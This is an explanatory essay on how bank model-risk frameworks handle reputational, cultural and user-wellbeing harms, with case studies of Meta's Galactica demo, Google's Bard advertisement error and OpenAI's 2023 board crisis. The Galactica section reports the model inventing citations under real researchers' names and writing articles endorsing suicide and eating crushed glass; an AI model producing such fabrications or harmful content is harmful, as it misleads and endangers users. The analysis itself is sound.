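# Reputational, cultural and user-wellbeing harms at AI companies, and why model-risk frameworks miss them

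## What model risk means, and what its definitions leave out

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model's wrong outputs, or on correct outputs used wrongly. The term comes from banking, where lenders and traders have relied on statistical models for decades. Supervisors expect banks to have a process, called model risk management, for developing, independently validating, monitoring and governing these models. Software firms similarly look for defects and rank them by the damage they could do.

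Much of the worst trouble at artificial intelligence companies has involved their reputation, their internal culture or the wellbeing of their users. In November 2022 Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, three days after its launch, amid widespread ridicule. A year later the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Safety researchers have resigned or lost their jobs at leading laboratories. Families have sued chatbot makers over the deaths of relatives who had held long conversations with the chatbots. Whether checks on a model's outputs could have caught any of this depends on what the checks cover, which depends first on how model risk is defined.

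### The guidance of 2011

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the main supervisors of US banks, issued joint guidance that bankers came to know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It defines model risk as the possibility of harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports".

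The agencies gave two main reasons why model risk occurs. The first is error, where the developers chose the wrong theory, drew a poor sample, made a coding mistake or used bad data. The second is misuse, where a sound model's accurate outputs are applied to a product, market or period it wasn't designed for. Misuse can be deliberate, as when a bank applies an old model to a new product, or it can happen gradually as customers change and the model stays the same.

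### One credit model, step by step

A hypothetical bank makes personal loans of $10,000 and wants to know how likely each applicant is to default within a year. It loses $6,000 on an average default and can absorb an expected loss of $600 per loan, so it refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. This example uses illustrative figures to follow the steps in the 2011 guidance.

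Development starts with a statement of purpose, here to assess applications from salaried customers. The developers fit a formula to 50,000 past loans and arrive at

z = −4.0 + 0.03 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) + 0.5 × (missed payments in the last two years)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who spends 40% of her income on debt and has missed one payment has z = −2.3, which gives a probability of 9.1%, so she gets the loan. Before release, the developers test how the formula responds when its inputs change. If her debt share were 45%, the probability would be 10.4% and the bank would refuse her. Near the cut-off, the decision therefore depends on how accurately people report their income, and the developers should record that as a limitation.

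Both sources of model risk, error and misuse, can easily arise with this formula. An error occurs if a data feed breaks and records zero missed payments for everyone. Another applicant with the same debts and two missed payments then comes out at 5.7% instead of 14.2%, and the bank makes a loan on which it should expect to lose about $850. Misuse occurs if the marketing department uses the same formula to offer loans to self-employed people. Those loans may go bad even if the arithmetic is correct, because the developers had no data on borrowers whose income varies from month to month.

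Validation is done by people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. The agencies split it into three parts. Validators first examine conceptual soundness, asking, for example, why a second missed payment should count exactly as much as the first and whether 50,000 loans from years of low unemployment resemble the loans to come. The second part is ongoing monitoring, which includes checks on data and code (these would find the broken feed), comparison with a benchmark such as a credit bureau's score, and a study of overrides. Suppose loan officers approved 200 applicants whom the model had refused. The model predicted that 26 of them would default, but only 10 did. The agencies advised that a model often needs revision when overrides consistently outperform it.

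The last part is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with events. Its best-known form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use. The bank makes 10,000 loans in the following year with an average predicted default rate of 4%, so it expects 400 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, and chance alone would keep the total between roughly 362 and 438 in 95 years out of 100. The actual total is 520, and the 120 extra defaults cost $720,000. The validators must decide whether the model lacks an important factor, whether it has the wrong form, or whether the excess was bad luck. Bad luck looks very unlikely, though a recession hits many borrowers at once and would make the 95% range too narrow. The validators propose raising the constant in the formula from −4.0 to −3.7. This would raise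 the first applicant's probability of default from 9.1% to 11.9%, and the bank would no longer lend to her.

The head of lending, whose bonus depends on volume, dislikes this. What happens next tests whether the bank has what the agencies called their guiding principle, "effective challenge", which means critical review of a model by people with the competence, independence and standing to force changes. The agencies said it depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence. They warned that users seldom question a model's results when they benefit from them, and the loan officers in the example overrode only refusals. The agencies wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and they looked for cases where validation had changed a model as proof of influence. A bank whose chief executive always sides with the head of lending does not have effective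 challenge, even if it has a validation department.

The 2011 guidance mentions reputation once, in a list of what model risk can lead to: financial loss, poor business and strategic decisions, or damage to a bank's reputation. It treats reputational damage as a possible consequence of model risk rather than a separate kind of risk, so the damage has to follow from a decision based on a faulty or misused model output. This would include the embarrassment if a newspaper reported that the hypothetical bank's model had led it to lend to people who plainly could not repay, but not if the newspaper reported that the bank's directors no longer speak to one another, since that involves no model output to validate.

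### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" whose numerical estimates rest on theory from statistics, economics or finance. This excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and purely rule-based software, but the default model above would still qualify. The new definition of model risk is the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", and it no longer mentions reputation.

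Under the new guidance, banks are to weigh a model's inherent risk (its complexity, assumptions and data quality) together with its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on it. The guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but covers them in much less detail. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the two texts and identifies the weaker emphasis on validators' independence as a notable shift. The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the validators' place in the organisation. The change is partly one of emphasis, since the agencies had already written in 2011 that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes".

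The legal weight changed too. The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. A bank therefore faces no criticism just for skipping validation, but it may face action if that leaves it in an unsafe condition.

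In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank is to choose suitable controls for them through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other AI models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects to leaving bankers to resolve concerns about AI by themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Growth rates that large usually start from a small base, but the objection doesn't depend on the figure, because the agencies excluded the most prominent new class of models before they had other guidance for it.

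The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin (2026-13) that announced the change, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request gathers evidence and imposes no rules. It was still only a plan on 12 June, when Reuters reported that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening (CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). The examiners were judging the answers under existing frameworks, including model risk management. That fits poorly with a text that had declared generative AI out of scope two months earlier.

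The bulletins that the OCC (2026) issued up to 13 November include no such request. The FDIC published a request for information that month, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the request concerns how the agency examines banks' information technology, with AI as one threat among several.

In the meantime, the OCC produced a framework for its own examiners, which it announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government now uses that phrase for artificial intelligence in general. The framework creates no new requirements, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive". Another law firm, Steptoe,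 notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that a one-off validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary from one run to the next, or whose vendor keeps changing it, as the credit example shows.

### Operational risk and reputation risk

Reputational damage might still fall under another of a bank's risk categories, most likely operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk but expressly excludes strategic and reputational risk. This may be because it is used to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. A fine or a settlement has a recorded amount and date, but there is no such record when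 customers quietly move their accounts elsewhere. So if a court penalised the hypothetical bank for discriminatory lending, the penalty would be an operational loss, but the business it lost through the publicity would not.

American examiners used to consider a wider range of risks. The OCC's handbook for them, *Model Risk Management* (2021), lists eight categories: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance, strategic and reputation. It defines reputation risk as the risk to a bank's financial condition and resilience "arising from negative public opinion". The OCC treated operational risk as the primary risk in using models, but it also wrote that weak model governance, biased results and insufficient consumer protection could raise reputation risk, and that a sound corporate culture helps form a good public image. Of all the bank texts, this one came closest to covering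 the troubles of the AI companies. The OCC rescinded it in April 2026 along with the 2011 guidance.

By then bank supervisors were already moving away from reputation risk. The OCC announced on 20 March 2025 that it would stop examining banks for it. The Federal Reserve followed on 23 June 2025, according to a notice now at the top of its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter to SR 11-7. The agencies mainly objected that the concept is subjective. An examiner who disliked a lawful line of business could call it a reputation risk and press the bank to drop the customer, a practice that critics call debanking. The OCC and the FDIC made the decision binding in a rule published on 10 April 2026. On 2 June, the three agencies reissued 15 guidance documents, on subjects from cyber-attacks to the financial exploitation of the elderly, with every reference to reputation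 risk removed (OCC, 2026). The decision restrains supervisors, but the Federal Reserve said in 2025 that banks could still use the concept in their own risk management.

Public opinion can bring down a bank in days, which counts against the agencies' argument. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a single day in March 2023. But that run also supports the agencies, because it followed the bank's announcement of heavy losses on its bonds. Examiners can look for such losses directly, under interest rate risk and liquidity risk, without guessing what the public will think. The argument is weaker where a loss of confidence has no financial cause that an examiner could have found first, as in several of the AI cases.

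### How software engineers rank failures

In software engineering, a defect is a flaw in the code or design, and an incident is an event that interrupts or degrades a service for users. Teams usually grade defects by severity (how bad the effect is) and priority (how soon they should be fixed). They grade incidents on a short scale of severity levels, based on how many users are affected and how badly.

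Many engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to study failures that have not happened yet. The US military set out the method in the late 1940s, and it later spread to spaceflight and car manufacturing. For each part of a system, the team lists the ways that part could fail, the effect and cause of each failure, and the controls already in place. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (the harm), occurrence (the likelihood) and detection, where 10 means the existing controls would almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

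The hypothetical bank's broken data feed might score 7 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 168. The detection score is high because a column of zeros looks like a column of good customers. A web form that crashes occasionally might score 4 × 5 × 2 = 40. An automatic alarm for missing data would cut the feed's detection score to 2 and its overall score to 42.

Multiplying the scores has a known weakness. They are ranks, so a 10 is not twice as bad as a 5, and a failure that could kill somebody but is rare and fairly easy to spot (10 × 2 × 2) gets the same 40 as the crashing form. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight. A more important limit for AI companies is that each entry in the analysis must describe a part that fails to do its job, which is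 hard to do for a chatbot that people like too much or a board that has lost faith in its chief executive.

### Three kinds of harm

These harms at AI companies fall into three kinds, which often occur together. Reputational harm is the loss an organisation suffers when customers, staff, investors or officials come to think worse of it, whether or not its products were faulty. Cultural harm is damage to an organisation's safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people inside it raise, hear and act on safety concerns. Wellbeing harm is damage to the mental health, relationships or independence of the people who use a product. It can build up over months of conversation, even when no single reply would fail a test.

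## Meta's Galactica demo, November 2022

Galactica was a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next fragment of a text and can therefore write new text. Meta AI, the company's research division, built it for scientists. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had more papers than they could read and that search engines only pointed them to documents. They proposed that a model trained on the literature could write review articles, encyclopedia entries and lecture notes itself.

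The team trained five versions, the largest with 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training text contained 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 83% of it came from 48 million papers, and the rest included code, reference works, chemical formulas and protein sequences. General models of the time trained on several times as much text, much of it from the open web. Taylor and colleagues bet that careful selection would make up for the smaller volume, and they ran the text through the model more than four times. They also put special markers around every reference, so that a user could write a sentence, add the opening marker and have the model fill in a paper to cite.

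Galactica's results were good for 2022. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, it wrote 68.2% of the equations correctly, compared with 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It solved 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning, compared with 8.8% for a Google model with more than four times as many parameters.

The citation tests are more relevant to what followed. The largest model identified the paper that introduced a given machine-learning method or dataset 51.9% of the time. When shown a passage from a real paper with the reference missing, it supplied the right one 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search-based system tested, so the team could fairly report an advance. But a scientist who relied on the feature would have got a different reference from the original author's nearly two times in three, and although some of those may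 have been reasonable substitutes, many were not.

Taylor and colleagues were open about much of this. They wrote that the model still favoured popular papers and probably needed additions before anyone used it in a product, and they advised against using it for general knowledge. The largest version scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model gives true answers. They acknowledged that this was low, though it was higher than the scores of two rival open models. They also called for a way to verify what language models write, which they thought was critical for any real application.

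### Three days online

Papers with Code, a Meta team that ran a website linking research papers to their code, launched the public demo on 15 November 2022. In its launch tweet, the team promised that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and generate Wiki articles (reproduced in Greene, *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, 2022). The website offered "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe" (Ars Technica, *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled*, 2022). Every answer carried a fine-print warning that language models are prone to hallucinate, or invent things.

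Visitors soon found fabrications in Galactica's answers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and found every answer wrong or biased, but authoritative in tone. One answer cited a nonexistent paper, with a code repository, under the name of Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reports that another attributed a fictitious paper to Thiemo Alldieck of Google. Asked on the blog AI Weirdness for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which nobody has achieved, Galactica returned a 1939 reference to a history of the laser.

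Some visitors deliberately sought worse output. Greene, a journalist, got Galactica to write research papers on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass, which the model recommended as a source of dietary silicon. Meta had blocked some sensitive terms, but this also drew complaints. Greene objected that a scientific assistant could not handle the word AIDS but would write racist history.

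Black worried mainly that scientists would paste Galactica's text into papers without the warning in the website's fine print, and that other papers would then cite the false references. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea. In her view, a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training text and none about what is true, so nobody should have been surprised. In March 2022, she and her colleague Chirag Shah had published a broader version of this argument, against using language models as search engines. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), they wrote that people looking for information need to explore and make sense of it, and that a system that matches and generates text does not support this.

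Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Galactica was a demo and compared it to a driving assistant, which helps a driver who remains responsible. The comparison works for an expert checking a draft in her own field. It works less well for a student, who cannot see a false reference the way a driver sees the road. LeCun also told Greene to read the section of the paper on toxicity and bias. For that section, the team had the model continue 5,000 opening lines from a standard test for 20 tokens each, about a sentence, and found much less toxic text than from other models. Greene had asked for whole documents on toxic premises. LeCun's figures and Greene's screenshots could both be accurate, because the test measured how the model usually behaved and Greene was looking for the worst it could do.

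Meta took the demo down on Thursday 17 November but left the models available to researchers. LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", and endorsed a post that blamed critics for the demo's removal. A blog post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), replies that Meta had decided to remove it. Meta's reasons are still not entirely clear. Joelle Pineau, then its vice-president for AI research, said a year later that the company wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using the system, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Ross Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the true reasons would astonish people, but that he was not sure he could discuss them.

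### What failed

One cause was the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks something other than the most probable next token. Taylor told Lambert that the team had turned it up to 0.7 for the demo to improve the writing, at the expense of the citations. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, the model almost always picks the first when the temperature is near zero, but only about 70% of the time at 0.7. That variety can make prose livelier, but a reference has only one correct title, and the model has to get every word of it right. With a 5% chance of error at each of ten words, it would get about 40% of titles wrong.

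In remarks from November 2023 that Willison (2023) reposted, Taylor wrote that eight overstretched people had released "a base model without checks" and should have known better. A base model has learned only to continue text, without the later training that teaches it to follow or decline instructions. The team hoped to collect real scientific questions from the public for that later training, and trusted that four disclaimers would be enough in the meantime.

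An ordinary bank validator could have caught much of this. The people who built the model also judged it ready, the demo ran on a setting that made the citations less accurate, and the paper already contained evidence that the citation feature often failed. Those are lapses in model risk management of the kind the 2011 guidance describes. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, took a similar view in *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. He admired the research but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo.

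A validator who rejected Galactica for inventing facts would also have rejected ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew its demo, and users quickly found that it also stated falsehoods confidently. It still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Pineau maintained that Galactica had invented less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores slightly support her claim, though the paper's comparison did not include ChatGPT. Both models invented facts, so something else must explain why they were received so differently.

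Pineau blamed the gap between what people expected and what the research could do. She said people wanted a product that would write their papers, and Meta had misjudged this. Her explanation is a little generous to Meta, whose launch tweet had encouraged that expectation. OpenAI described the same weakness prominently when it announced ChatGPT. Galactica also had warnings, but they contradicted the advertising. Bender made this point in a joke, reprinted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, about a company that offers all of humanity's knowledge and then admits that the system makes things up. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the name was also a mistake because it recalls the Encyclopedia Galactica, science fiction's compendium of everything known.

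The audience probably made this worse. Meta had addressed scientists, who routinely check references and could look up their own names, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem has nothing to check. A specialist audience may explain why the criticism of Galactica was so fast and well informed. But scientists and journalists also published ChatGPT's mistakes, and its growth continued, so the audience doesn't explain why similar criticism did OpenAI so little damage.

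Taylor put more weight on Meta's reputation. He doubted that a better model or even training on human feedback would have helped, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election. He thought the language-model revolution was always going to start at a company with less "reputational baggage". This is plausible, but Taylor led the project, so the theory also suits him. Meta's later record counts partly against it. The company released its Llama models under the Meta name from February 2023 and, as Taylor said, won a good reputation for open research. But ChatGPT had by then changed what people expected of language models, so Llama's reception is not a clear test of his theory.

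Of the explanations, critics discussed the interface least, though it may matter a great deal. A visitor to Galactica typed a title and received an article written as if the title's premise were true, so a request for the benefits of eating glass returned an article describing benefits. Lambert recalled that even a poem about a sad goldfish required the user to format the request as a heading. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback to hold a conversation, in which it could question a premise or refuse, and the user could object to an answer. A false statement looks more like a forgery in a formatted article with references than in a chat, where it looks like the other party's mistake.

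Two launches are too few to separate these explanations properly. The claims and the interface have the best support, because they differed most clearly between the two products and connect directly to the outputs that people shared. Meta controlled both but could not change its own past, which the team knew about. Taylor told Lambert that they had expected the public might not be ready, "especially with the Meta branding", and had taken the risk because they wanted to be first.

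The episode changed how Meta released its next model. Researchers had to fill in a form to get the first Llama, and when asked why, LeCun blamed the "vitriol" over Galactica. The model leaked within about a week anyway. Public records of AI incidents note the damage to Meta but don't measure it. The OECD's automatically written summary, *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022), mentions reputational harm. The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI's Scientific Paper Generator Reportedly Produced Inaccurate and Harmful Content* lists Meta among the parties harmed but classifies the incident only as false or misleading information.

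### Putting a price on lost reputation

Finance researchers estimate such losses with an event study, which asks how far a company's share price moved beyond what the market would predict. They first take a quiet period before the event and fit a line that relates the share's daily return to the market's. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a paper on stock classification, uses the conventional form, with data from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. The line has two numbers, α (the share's average daily drift) and β (how strongly it follows the market). Then

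abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

If the news took several days to come out, researchers add up the abnormal returns for those days and multiply the total by the company's earlier market value to get the loss in money. They then subtract the direct cost of the event, such as fines, compensation and refunds, and the remainder is the estimate of lost reputation. A company that loses $500 million in abnormal market value and pays $200 million in fines and refunds has, on this measure, lost $300 million of reputation.

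A research demo with no customers would hardly affect the share price of a company as large as Meta, so the usual example of an AI error hurting a company's shares comes from Google. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 7.7% that day, while the S&P 500 fell 1.1% (Valetkevitch, 2023, *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink*). The fall cut Alphabet's market value by about $100 billion.

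With illustrative values of 0.05% for α and 1.2 for β, the predicted return is 0.05 − 1.2 × 1.1, or −1.27%, and the abnormal return is −7.7 + 1.27, or −6.43%. On $1.3 trillion, that is a loss of about $84 billion. If the share's unexplained daily movements normally had a standard deviation of 1.7%, this one was nearly four times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. Correcting an advertisement costs almost nothing, and there were no fines or refunds to subtract, so under the formula practically all of the $84 billion counts as reputational loss.

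Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, drew a similar conclusion on the day, but the shares had other reasons to fall. Google also held an event on 8 February, and Reuters' *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (2023) attributes the selloff both to the error and to the event, which failed to impress. The presentation gave few details of how Bard would work with Google's search engine, according to Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023), and Microsoft had shown off a new version of its own search engine, Bing, the day before. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% at one point. Investors may have decided that competition would reduce Google's earnings from search, which would have been reasonable even if the advertisement had been perfect. Trading volume in Alphabet was nearly three times its recent average, according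 to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*, which confirms that something surprised investors but doesn't show what. Since news of the error and the event came out on the same day, daily prices can't separate their effects.

The estimate also depends on the benchmark. Using the Nasdaq index, which fell 1.7% that day, with the same α and β lowers it from $84 billion to about $74 billion. Alphabet was also the biggest drag on both indexes, so part of the market's fall was its own. A rival's gains can distort the result in the other direction. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news at Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD also rises, and Intel's loss looks larger than it was. Finally, an abnormal return reflects what investors believed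 on one day. According to the textbook chapter *Event Studies*, the claim that it measures value gained or lost needs separate evidence.

Averaging over many events should cancel some of this noise. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This supports conventional model checks, which test accuracy best, but it is weaker evidence that the accuracy failures were serious in themselves. The Bard error, for example, was a wrong fact about a telescope, and an engineer would have ranked it near the bottom for severity.

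A smaller study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), reports an average cumulative loss of 21.04% at five US firms. That is almost three times Alphabet's fall, but with only five firms, one collapse could produce that average. If four firms had lost 5% each, a loss of about 85% at the fifth would be enough. Firms with AI incidents in the study also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them, so some of the loss may reflect existing financial problems. The method often can't measure the other kinds of harm because it needs a share price. OpenAI, for example, had no publicly traded shares when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

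## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman ran a nonprofit that controlled a company, and the company's investors had no vote on the board. The founders had set up the nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 they added a company that could raise outside money, capped its investors' profits, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. Altman designed the arrangement to protect the work from the capital markets, according to *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023). By late 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a board seat.

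David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission and that one of their main jobs is to choose and judge the chief executive. He said they may properly discharge one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's board could therefore lawfully remove a chief executive who was not advancing its mission, even if he was making other people rich.

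In practice, the company depended on people who had no obligation to the board. Microsoft supplied the computing power. The staff held stakes in the company, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of some of those stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Ignoring dilution, employees' stakes would also have roughly tripled in value, as long as the company stayed intact until the sale.

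The board had also shrunk from nine directors to six during 2023. The remaining directors were Altman, co-founder and board chairman Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. A majority now took four votes instead of five. Sutskever later said in a deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

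### Five days

On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, removed Brockman as chairman, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day. In a message over the weekend, staff were told that the decision was due to a breakdown in communications, and not to malfeasance or anything related to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

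The directors gave no examples, and other people supplied the explanation. McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible for a director whose only duty was to the mission, but alarming for anyone whose job and savings were tied to the company. Sutskever also described a very brief discussion of a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He was very unhappy about the idea, and it went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

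On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to any other OpenAI employees. This made threatening to leave much less risky, because nobody would have to look for work alone. On Monday employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Hundreds had signed when MacLellan wrote that day, and more than 700 of about 770 staff eventually did. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Some people probably signed because their colleagues had, and nobody knows how many would have left, but the directors could not risk testing the threat.

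Altman returned late on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became the third director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Microsoft received a non-voting seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The share sale went ahead a few months after the crisis.

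### What the directors said under oath

The fullest evidence about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Toner testified that no single event had led to the dismissal. She described a pattern of concerns about Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Several of her examples involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft whose review risky models had to pass before public release. She said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the board's approval, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, after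 Altman told the directors it needed no safety review (Local News Matters, 2026). She also recalled that Altman had asked to speak to her about a research paper she co-wrote that October, which discussed criticism of OpenAI's safeguards while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

McCauley was more concerned with how this spread. She said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, and that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. A nonprofit board that meets occasionally has few ways to learn what a company is doing except through its chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, said the board had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also disliked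 a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, although both had disclosed their investments and did not vote. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence deserves less weight than Toner's or McCauley's.

Sutskever made the most detailed accusation. He spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outsiders because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear. His answers under questioning made the memo look weaker. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had not contacted several of the people it named. He had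 accused Altman of misleading Murati about another executive's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but he said he did not know whether the model had gone through one. He still stood by his view, but said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He had also, at least at one point, supported removing Toner over her paper.

Murati confirmed much of the substance, testifying that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he undermined her. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing the letter.

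Altman rejected the accusation and told the court that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. He had spoken more openly about the board's power in an earlier podcast interview, which came up at the trial. He said then that the directors could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". According to California Insider, he called that a governance failure of its own kind. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about this, he said that the old board had technically dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is accurate, but the board rehired him and appointed its successors only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

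### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a short summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust between him and the previous board, not to worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised them for acting quickly and without warning, making no full inquiry and giving Altman no chance to respond. The directors had expected to ease a management problem and had not foreseen that they would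 destabilise the company.

Toner's account and these findings can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. She complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, some of which concerned safety reviews. A director may think GPT-4 Turbo is harmless and still object when the chief executive misinforms her about whether it needed checking. The list of excluded concerns covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but does not mention statements to the board, which the directors had complained about.

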